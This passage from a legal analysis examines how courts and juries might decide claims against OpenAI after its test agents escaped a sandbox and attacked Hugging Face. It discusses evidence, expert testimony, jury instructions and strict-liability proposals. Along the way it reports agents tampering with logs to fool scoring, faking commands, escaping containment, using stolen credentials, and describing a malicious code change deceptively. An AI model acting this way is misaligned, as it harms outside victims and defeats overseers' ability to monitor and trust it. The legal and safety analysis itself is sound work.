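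The hearsay rule is probably no obstacle either. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a driver challenged photographs and data from a red-light camera. The California Supreme Court held that they were not hearsay, because under the Evidence Code only a person can make a statement. By the same logic, an agent's written reasoning is not hearsay. A judge might hesitate, though, because an agent, unlike a camera, can write false sentences.

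OpenAI could dispute the accuracy of particular log entries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to fool the test's scoring program, and some transcripts contained faked commands. A claimant could answer by comparing OpenAI's logs with Hugging Face's own record of the agents' actions. Entries that match that record are unlikely to be invented.

It is harder to check whether an agent's written reasoning reflects why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked for cases where a model had used the hint to choose its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Those models are now old, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat an agent's written reasoning as a reliable account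 of why it acted.

This weakness matters much less for proving notice. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token. The agent's real reasons don't affect whether that statement would have alarmed a reader. The statement was on OpenAI's servers, and anyone who read it could have stopped the run.

An agent's reasoning that nobody read is at most evidence of constructive notice. An automated alert on that text is better evidence because it shows that the developer's own system detected the danger, although the alert may also have gone unread. To prove actual knowledge, a claimant needs evidence that a person opened the transcript or the alert and understood it. Records of which employees opened which files, and when, could therefore be more valuable than the agent's reasoning.

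Another AI model is often the first to review the records of an agent's behavior. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. Neither the agent's reasoning nor the monitoring model's conclusion counts as the company's knowledge until it reaches somebody who can act on it.

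The agents' reasoning can be indirect evidence about the people who ran the test. If many agents repeated an instruction to solve a task no matter what, that would be evidence of what OpenAI's staff had told them. Similar reasoning during training would be evidence of what researchers were prepared to tolerate, if they had read it and continued to reward it. In both cases, the claimant would need the instructions or training records to confirm what people had decided.

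### Expert witnesses and outside investigators

A jury will need experts to explain the logs. Under Federal Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. California judges can also exclude speculative expert testimony under *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon was a small dental implant company whose highest annual profit was about $101,000. Its expert claimed that the university's mishandling of a clinical trial had cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, because its implant was so innovative that it would have become a market leader. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony.

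An expert on AI agents could make a similar mistake by assuming that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. The expert would do better to run the monitors available in June on transcripts from that month and report how many real escapes they caught and how many false alarms they raised.

Yao thinks courts should rely on logs because research on the internal workings of neural networks is not yet reliable enough to support a legal case. In California, since *People v. Kelly* (1976), a party offering evidence from a new scientific technique has had to show that the relevant scientists generally accept the technique as reliable. Evidence of a model's intentions drawn from its internal activity would probably fail that test, and it would not show what any person knew.

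Outside investigations can supply context that individual logs lack. But Wijk and colleagues' report is hearsay if a claimant uses it to prove what happened. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "commissioned and published" the report, so a claimant might argue that OpenAI authorised its contents. That argument is weak, because a company can commission an independent report without agreeing with it.

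Calling the investigators as witnesses and putting the underlying logs in evidence is safer than having an expert relay the investigators' report. Under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert witness in California cannot present facts about the case as true merely because they appear in someone else's report.

The investigators' use of AI to read the transcripts would then become an issue. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed to one of the investigators' own examples. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a misleadingly innocent description. The first AI summary of the transcript did not make the deception clear. A second model flagged that summary as possibly overstating the problem, partly because other agents had approved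 the change. Lawyers for either side could cite this example to argue that people must check the important passages themselves.

Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would address part of this problem. It would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert opinion coming from a person. An AI model's analysis of a thousand transcripts would probably qualify, while a plain record of an agent's commands probably would not. The proposal was not in force in December 2026, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

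### Improvements after the attack

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code and Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bar claimants from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, partly so that companies will not put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. In a claim against OpenAI, Hugging Face therefore could not use the company's stronger sandboxes and new monitors for that purpose. It may be able to introduce them if OpenAI argues that such precautions were impossible or too expensive.

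The repairs of 5 and 6 July came before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so the rule should not exclude them. A claimant could use them to show that OpenAI knew Artifactory was vulnerable, and OpenAI could use them to show that it responded. Similarly, OpenAI's August improvements would be admissible in a case about an attack in December.

Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule covers repairs but not the investigations that lead to them. On that view, OpenAI's finding that product instructions could have greatly reduced attacks outside the agents' task is admissible, while its decision to adopt new controls is not. The technical report contains both, so a judge might have to black out parts of it before the jury sees it.

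### Getting hold of the records

OpenAI holds the strongest evidence. In a letter in early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions, of recommendations for more human monitoring, and of when the company discovered the attack. They warned of court sanctions if evidence was lost and demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

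A duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which for OpenAI was probably 20 July, when it connected the attack to its own agents. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the company had not preserved about 10 per cent of the agents' activity logs. If the logs were routinely deleted before 20 July, the loss would not usually be punishable. If they were lost later, a federal judge still could not tell jurors to assume they were unfavourable to OpenAI unless the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

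The research model is also evidence. OpenAI put its copies in restricted storage, which preserves them but keeps outsiders from testing them. An expert for the claimant might want to rerun the model with different instructions, and a court could allow this under strict security conditions.

Alabama went further than asking OpenAI to preserve records and issued a subpoena on 20 August with a deadline of 14 September, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including one for the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when and why. The list of names would help investigators find witnesses, but it could make staff more reluctant to raise concerns, especially as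 the request has no time limit.

Xinhua reports that California served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. In a November complaint, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state had received very little evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, because communications with outsiders seldom record what engineers told their managers. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court appears to have ruled on whether its answers were adequate.

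With the lawsuit, the state has stronger tools. It can demand internal documents, question employees under oath, and require OpenAI to provide the person who knows most about a subject, such as the July restart. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply.

### Lawyers and post-incident reviews

OpenAI can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Companies that suffer a cyberattack often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping these protections will cover the findings.

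Courts have differed on whether a company must hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the work, but Mandiant was already under contract to do much the same job, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2017, a federal judge in California let the credit agency Experian withhold another Mandiant report, because Experian's lawyers had commissioned it for litigation and had not given the full version to the company's incident team.

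OpenAI's technical report supports both sides. It describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", which suggests legal work. It also says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate findings and identify changes to technology and procedures, work that any company would need after an attack even if nobody sued. A judge would probably want to know who received CrowdStrike's findings and whether OpenAI ran a separate, non-legal investigation.

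Privilege does not protect the facts themselves. An engineer who saw forbidden internet access in May can refuse to repeat what she told OpenAI's lawyers about it, but she still has to answer questions about what she saw and whom she told at the time.

### Staff testimony and the dismissals

Employees can explain what the documents leave out, such as whether a manager read a warning or whether a message was meant as a joke. The attorneys general's letter relies on press reports in which unnamed sources described disconnected monitoring systems and staff who struggled to keep up with the data. Those reports are useful leads, but a claimant would have to find the sources and persuade them to testify. Employees, unlike the company, can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. In a California civil case, the jury is not allowed to hold that refusal against anyone.

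On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

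The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

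Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. OpenAI's investigation file and the researchers' messages to METR would help show how far each account is true. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. METR is not clearly one of these recipients, so the researchers' legal protection may depend on what they also reported internally.

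The dismissals would do little to help a claimant in a hacking case prove what OpenAI knew in July. None of the three is known to have warned the company about its sandbox before the attack. Their letter came after they lost their jobs, so it does not count as OpenAI's own statement, and they would have to testify in person about anything they saw. OpenAI's lawyers would suggest that they held a grudge, but that argument would be much weaker against any message one of them had sent to a manager in June.

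## How would a lay jury decide?

A judge will probably decide all three pending California suits without a jury. Jurors are more likely to decide a prosecution or a damages claim by a company that an AI agent has attacked.

### Which claims reach a jury

California's constitution preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil case that had one in 1850. These are mainly "legal" claims, which seek money to compensate for an injury. Judges decide "equitable" claims, which seek court orders or the surrender of profits.

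Judges decide UCL claims without a jury because the claims are equitable, according to Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye's opinion in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020). District attorneys from four counties had sued a company that allegedly misled borrowers about how much its repayment service would save them. They sought civil penalties as well as an injunction, and the company demanded a jury. An appeal court agreed with the company, relying on a US Supreme Court decision about penalties in federal court. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that the federal right to a civil jury does not apply in state courts and that applying the UCL's broad standards calls for a judge's experience and discretion.

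LASST and the four advocacy groups want injunctions, so they have no obvious route to a jury. The state's UCL claim closely resembles the one in *Nationwide*. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the claim includes civil penalties and disgorgement of profits, and the court in *Nationwide* listed disgorgement among the equitable remedies.

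The state's public nuisance claim is slightly less certain to be decided without a jury, because the court limited its decision to the UCL and the false advertising law. But the California Attorney General's complaint in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* seeks abatement, a traditional equitable remedy, rather than damages. A judge also decided the lead paint case without a jury. A judge may ask a jury for an advisory verdict, but does not have to follow it.

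If Hugging Face sued for damages, either side could demand a jury. Some claimants also bring equitable claims, which a judge decides. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private suit in San Francisco, combines negligence and product liability claims with an equitable claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the plaintiff has demanded a jury. In such a case, a California judge can decide the equitable claim first, and the judge's findings may then bind the jury.

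Other states have different rules. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a consumer protection suit brought by the state's attorney general. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a negligence claim and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A Florida jury might therefore judge OpenAI's care before a California jury does, though the Florida suit mainly concerns ChatGPT, not hacking tests.

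A developer charged with a serious crime can have a jury, which must be unanimous to convict. In a California civil case, nine of the twelve jurors can decide the verdict. English judges decide almost all negligence claims alone, so an English jury would probably hear such a case only if prosecutors brought a serious criminal charge.

### The instructions

The judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, then instructs the jury on the remaining questions. California has standard instructions for this, but the July supplement (Judicial Council of California, 2026) lists no new or revised instructions about AI. A judge would have to adapt the general ones.

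On negligence, the claimant might ask the judge to supplement the usual instruction on reasonable care with one that Justia lists as "Amount of Caution Required in Dangerous Situations". It calls for extreme caution in inherently dangerous activities. The developer would object that running software is not like handling explosives. That objection is good for an ordinary coding model, but weaker if the developer has removed the model's filters and told it to hack.

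Under the standard jury instruction on causation, a careless defendant whose conduct contributed substantially to the harm stays liable even if somebody or something else did too. Jurors can therefore still find against the developer even if they partly blame a flaw in software it bought.

A judge would probably not define gross negligence for the jury unless the victim was a customer of the developer and had signed a waiver. The Judicial Council of California tells judges to define the term only when a statute or earlier case makes it relevant.

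The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025) defines recklessness as knowing that harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarding the risk. But that instruction is for elder abuse cases, and the nearest question in a hacking case would be malice. Jurors could find malice only if the developer meant to cause injury or its conduct was despicable, which the standard instruction explains as "so vile, base, or contemptible" that reasonable people would despise it. A juror could believe that a manager knowingly took a serious risk without despising what he did, especially if he was trying to find out whether a model was safe.

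### An example of a verdict form

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's hacking test, breaks into a cold-storage company's control system and turns off the refrigeration, spoiling $2 million worth of food that the company owns. Three weeks earlier, an engineer had reported that agents in the same test were getting onto the internet, and the head of research had let the test continue. The cold-storage company had never changed the factory password on its controls. Because the food is physical property, the economic loss rule does not bar the claim.

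The jury might receive a form like this, without the second column:

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Was the developer negligent? If not, stop here. | The engineer's report, what the developer did about it, and what it would have cost to close the route to the internet |
| 2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing the harm? If not, stop here. | Records of how the agent got out, and an expert's test of whether closing the route would have kept it in |
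| 3. How much did the cold-storage company lose? | Stock records and invoices |
| 4. Was the cold-storage company also negligent, and was that a substantial factor? If not, skip question 5. | The factory password, and whether the agent used it |
| 5. What percentage of the fault belongs to each company? | All of the above |
| 6. Is it highly probable that an officer, director or managing agent of the developer acted with malice? | What the head of research had read, whether she realised that an attack on outsiders was probable, and whether she had enough authority over company policy |

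If the jury put 20 per cent of the fault on the cold-storage company, the developer would owe $1.6 million. Nine jurors must agree on each answer, but they need not be the same nine.

Question 6 is the hardest for the claimant. The engineer's report is strong evidence on question 1 even if nobody senior read it, but weak evidence on question 6 without proof that the head of research knew what was in it. She might also say that she expected the agents to read a few web pages, not to attack anybody. If the jury answered yes to question 6, it would then set the amount of punitive damages. A developer can insist that jurors hear nothing about its wealth until that stage, which is valuable protection for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

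Jurors have to answer these questions using only what they hear in court. The standard admonition at the start of a trial forbids them to do their own research or use online tools, so a juror who does not know what a sandbox is may not ask ChatGPT.

### Explaining the technology

In a trial over the Hugging Face attack, the claimant's lawyer might tell jurors that OpenAI kept its agents in a locked workshop with a hatch for ordering parts. Agents got out through the hatch in May. In July, OpenAI found that somebody had tampered with the hatch, repaired it and had agents back at work within two days. OpenAI's lawyer could accept all of that and add that companies around the world use the same hatch, and that nobody knew about the last weak spot.

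Both descriptions are fair but limited. The claimant's makes the repairs sound more casual than they may have been, and OpenAI's does not explain why it needed a hatch to the outside when it could have put the parts in the workshop beforehand. Neither gives jurors much idea of what an agent is, so the lawyers would probably compare agents to more familiar things.

**An unsupervised employee.** A claimant could compare the agents to a team of burglars whom a company hired to test its own locks, told to keep trying and then left alone for days. California has a standard jury instruction on negligent supervision, under which an employer is liable if it knew or should have known that an employee was unfit and created a particular risk. The comparison helps jurors see why supervision matters. But an employee has a mind and legal responsibilities of his own, and jurors may assume that an employer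 is always liable for what its staff do at work. The law does not yet treat agents as employees. The comparison can also mislead in the developer's favour, by suggesting that a rogue employee is to blame. A judge might stop the developer's lawyer from arguing this, because section 1714.46 rules out blaming the AI.

The developer might compare itself to a zoo whose tiger escaped through a gap that no keeper had noticed. The claimant could use the same comparison, because everybody knows that a tiger needs a good cage. But a zoo, unlike the developer, does not create its animals or train them to get past barriers, and tigers cannot leave each other notes about security, as the agents did. "Escape" is also a misleading word for what happened in July, because much of the agents' activity still depended on OpenAI's computers, from which they sent commands to other people's machines. Jurors who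 picture an escaped tiger may think that nobody could have stopped the agents, but ending the test would have stopped those running in it.

Jurors might think of the agents as household appliances, and Hugging Face's chief executive has already compared them to a dishwasher. The comparison suits a developer because a faulty dishwasher suggests an honest engineering mistake, and nobody thinks the machine is wicked. It would also remind jurors who are inclined to treat an agent as a person that it is a machine. However, a dishwasher that cannot finish its task does not look for another way to do it on someone else's property. A dishwasher's owner can also assume that the manufacturer has finished testing it, whereas OpenAI was still testing its agents.

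A developer could compare its hacking tests to crash tests, in which carmakers destroy cars on purpose to make them safer. This is probably the developer's best comparison, because it explains why a responsible company would tell a model to attack something. The claimant would almost certainly reply that carmakers crash their cars on a closed track, and this car left the track and hit a stranger. The comparison also understates how hard it is to contain an agent, because a car on a test track does not search for a way out. It may also remind older jurors of the Ford Pinto, which Ford was accused of selling despite knowing from crash tests that its fuel tank was dangerous.

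### What research on jurors suggests

Jurors would know from the start of the trial that the attack had happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much this knowledge matters. They asked people whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge during the winter, when debris could collect under it and cause a flood. Some participants imagined a hearing before the winter, and others imagined a trial after a flood had damaged a nearby business. The same legal rule applied to both groups, and the precaution was worth taking if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

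Of the people looking ahead, 24 per cent thought the city should pay for the operator, while 57 per cent of those looking back found the city negligent for not having done so. A third group also looked back, but was warned about hindsight and advised to consider other ways things could have turned out. Their answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

This is bad for a developer that made a reasonable judgement and was unlucky, and a judge's warning about hindsight may not help it much. But the participants read a short written case, rather than hearing weeks of evidence and deliberating with eleven other people. A flood also differs from an attack that staff had some warning of. If a developer's engineers wrote down the danger beforehand, jurors have less need to guess what was foreseeable. Hindsight can still distort how jurors read the engineers' messages, because the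 engineer who turned out to be right will stand out from those who worried about something else.

Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges. Those who knew how an appeal had ended were more likely to say they would have predicted that result. OpenAI therefore cannot expect to avoid hindsight bias in the pending suits just because no jury will hear them.

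A developer that weighed the risk carefully may get less credit than it expects. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of a carmaker that had left a dangerous defect in its cars. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save. Respondents tended to be harsher on the company when it had done this analysis. Punitive awards also tended to be higher when the company had put a higher value on each life, as a more cautious company would. The respondents seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point for their awards.

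These results are a problem for negligence law, because Learned Hand's formula is based on this kind of comparison. They also complicate lawyers' advice that developers document their decisions about safeguards. A memo explaining that a stronger sandbox would cost $2 million and prevent $500,000 of expected damage might satisfy Hand's formula and still infuriate a jury. But Viscusi's scenarios involved deaths, and people dislike seeing a price on a life much more than on a server. A memo about computer repairs would probably cause less anger, unless the computers belonged to a hospital and their failure could harm patients.

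Experiments on newer technology have had mixed results. In three experiments with 5,903 participants, Julian De Freitas and colleagues described crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault (*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*). People still held its maker more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary car in the same position, apparently because they could more easily imagine the self-driving car avoiding the crash. A developer might face similarly high expectations. But Awad and colleagues found that people blame a human driver more than an automated car when both make mistakes (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, 2020). If jurors thought the same way about hacking, they would put most of the blame on a criminal who directed an agent. In an internal test there is no such criminal, and the developer's staff are the nearest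 people to blame.

A medical study may be more relevant than either, because it concerns people who overrule a machine's warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, compared with 50 per cent if the system had missed it too. The 73 per cent fell to about 49 per cent when participants also learned how often the system's alerts were false. That information made much less difference in the cancer case.

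OpenAI's on-call staff also received an alert, on 27 June, and advised that the test did not need to stop. The study suggests that the alert would hurt OpenAI with a jury, and that OpenAI should tell jurors how many false alarms its monitors raised that month. The comparison with a radiologist is limited, because a radiologist decides about one patient and has professional training that jurors respect, whereas the on-call staff had already traced the suspicious activity to a particular test and knew that it was real.

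Jury consultants, who advise lawyers on how jurors are likely to react, have begun to comment on AI cases. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, writes that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is plausible and fits the research on hindsight, but it is a practitioner's prediction. No jury is known to have decided a case about an attack by an escaped agent, and consultants have an interest in persuading companies that juries are dangerous.

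### The social media trial in Los Angeles

A California jury recently had to decide what two technology companies knew about the dangers of their products. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their services since childhood. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, with 70 per cent of the responsibility on Meta and the rest on YouTube. They also found malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

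The plaintiff's lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. They showed jurors an exchange in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and the company's staff to pushers. They also cited Project Myst, a Meta research project which found that parents' supervision did little to control teenagers' compulsive use. Taken alone, the exchange could have been a joke between colleagues. The research was less vivid but probably better evidence of notice, because Meta had deliberately studied the risk and recorded what it found.

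The lawyers also questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in front of the jury. They could ask what he had known and why he had made particular decisions, such as allowing filters that imitate cosmetic surgery after experts had raised concerns. Meta replied that the lawyers had chosen documents selectively and that the woman's problems had other causes, including a difficult home life in childhood.

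The companies then asked the judge to order a new trial or override the jury (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (KEIB AM 1150, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled by early December, so the verdict could still be overturned.

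A claimant against OpenAI could use the same method, relying on the records of 27 June and the July restart instead of the Meta documents, and questioning whoever approved the restart. But the case would be harder to win. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies had designed their services to be addictive, and those services were working as intended when they harmed the young woman in that case, whereas OpenAI built its sandbox to contain agents and it failed to do so. Jurors may also sympathise more with a young woman who became ill than with a software company that has a large repair bill.

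The Los Angeles jury found the conduct bad enough for punitive damages, but it awarded only as much in punitive damages as in compensation. That was far less than the $200 million in punitive damages that a Miami jury added in the Tesla case. If a jury followed the Los Angeles approach in a case against OpenAI over a $1 million clean-up, it would award another $1 million in punitive damages.

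## Should developers be liable without the usual proof of fault?

Victims and prosecutors often have to rely on a developer's own records to prove its carelessness, knowledge or intent, so some lawmakers and scholars want to remove part of the burden of proof or shift it to the developer. Others want to protect developers from some claims altogether.

### Wild animals

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm an activity causes, even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. It traditionally applies to people who keep wild animals, so if a tiger escapes and injures a neighbour, its keeper has to pay however secure the cage was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would apply a similar rule to AI developers, according to The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* (2026). A victim would still have to prove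 that the AI system caused the loss and that the law covers that kind of loss, but would not have to prove that a precaution the developer skipped, such as a better sandbox, was worth its cost.

In the invented example used earlier to explain Learned Hand's formula, a developer is not negligent if it declines to spend $2 million on a sandbox that would prevent an expected loss of $500,000, so strangers bear the loss if an agent escapes. Under strict liability the developer would bear the loss, but it still would not buy the sandbox, because the expected loss is less than the sandbox's price. It might, however, cancel the test. If the test is worth only $300,000 to the developer, it would be worth running under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

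*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's main economic argument is that liability deals directly with what he sees as the central problem, which is that developers put other people at risk without paying for it.

Whether an AI agent is more like a tiger or a dog is debatable. Traditionally, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that this particular dog was unusually dangerous. A contributor to the Harvard Gazette (2026) similarly separates "domestic" AI agents, which ought to follow the law, from wild ones. A coding assistant that many people use every day is more like the dog, and OpenAI's highly persistent research model, running without filters, is more like the tiger. If a court applied the rule for dogs, the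 victim would again have to prove what the developer knew about its agents' past behaviour.

The comparison also leaves unclear who the keeper is once a developer has released a model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The user was directing the agent, but the developer had trained it. Either could be considered the keeper, whereas in an internal test the keeper is plainly the developer.

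### Abnormally dangerous activities

A court could impose strict liability without waiting for a new statute. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs with blasting and nuclear waste, which remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Judges in California and many other states consider six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts:

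- how high the risk of harm is
- how serious the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community

The third factor is a problem for Hugging Face. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful maintenance of the car could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. OpenAI could make the same argument. Stronger evidence that cutting the connection to Artifactory would have contained the agents makes it harder to argue that care could not have prevented the attack. Porcaro would answer that safeguards on such complex systems are bound to be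 imperfect. That may be true of released models, but it is less convincing for a test that could have run offline.

Porcaro also acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than financial loss and data theft. Hugging Face would therefore face the same obstacle as in a negligence claim.

English law has an older version of the rule. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the mill owner liable without proof of carelessness. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the reservoir to a sandbox and raises the question of foreseeability. Since *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), claimants have had to show that the type of damage was foreseeable. The rule protects interests in land, so applying it to files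 on a server would be a considerable stretch.

### New York and Rhode Island

Legislators can write a rule without these limits. New York's S8833 and Rhode Island's H8052 propose strict liability for AI developers, though neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. An earlier Rhode Island bill, S358 of 2025, shows how such a law could work. It covered injuries to people who were not using the model, where the model did something that would have been negligent, a deliberate wrong or a crime if a human had done it.

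Under a law like that, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in, that a human doing the same would have committed a wrong, and that the break-in caused its losses. OpenAI has admitted the first, and the second should not be difficult to prove. What OpenAI's engineers saw in May would not matter. But the law would help Hugging Face only if its definition of injury included the cost of investigating an attack that destroyed nothing.

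### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability for software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including AI systems, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant need not prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A court also presumes a defect if the manufacturer disobeys an order to disclose evidence.

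Only individuals can claim, though they need not have bought the product. If an agent disables a hospital's equipment and injures a patient, the patient can sue under the directive but the hospital cannot. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes.

It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. If an agent wipes a family's photographs, the family can recover the cost of restoring them, unless they can do so from a backup for free. A freelance photographer who loses her clients' pictures can't recover that cost, because she used them for work. Copying someone's private files without altering them doesn't destroy or corrupt them, so the victim would have to rely on data protection law.

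Hugging Face could not claim under the directive, because it is a company. OpenAI would also have a defence for the research model if it never placed the model on the market or put it into service in the EU. The directive is more useful to individuals when a criminal misuses a released model, because the criminal's wrongdoing does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. However, in most member states a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, not just its own knowledge, was too limited for anyone to discover the defect.

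### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) proposes a new crime for companies, based on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under that offence, a large organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to stop the fraud.

A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence would cover tests. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the system or any employee knew or intended anything. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

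Putting the burden of proof on the company would weaken the incentive not to look for dangers. A developer that keeps few records is harder to convict under present law, but it would struggle to prove its defence under Slabe's offence. A trial of OpenAI would mostly concern the sightings in May and June and the quality of the July repairs, and the company would have to explain why those repairs were enough.

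The threshold would be hard to set. Slabe describes the damage from this summer's incidents as contained, and a threshold high enough to exclude trivial intrusions might exclude the Hugging Face attack too. The defence also needs a precise definition. Slabe calls it "reasonable precautions" in one place and "all reasonable care" in another, and a jury might well find that OpenAI had taken the first but not the second.

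In the United States, placing the burden of proof on developers could face a constitutional challenge. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, but in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the US Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. A legislature could probably make reasonable precautions a defence that the developer must prove. But a defendant could cite Slabe's own description of the crime as in substance "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed", which suggests that carelessness is really an element of the crime.

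### Treating an AI's conduct as the company's

Legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes changing the rule that a company can act only through human beings. As Slabe explains the proposal, an AI's conduct would count as a company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Courts could then apply the existing law on employees' crimes, and would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

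A prosecutor would still have to prove control, benefit and a pattern. OpenAI had set the agents' task and could have ended the test, although it could argue that it had lost control of them. Hundreds of agents worked on the break-in for more than a day, which is a much clearer pattern than a single mistaken command. Benefit is less certain because the attack did not help the agents in the test, but present law requires only that an employee meant to benefit the company.

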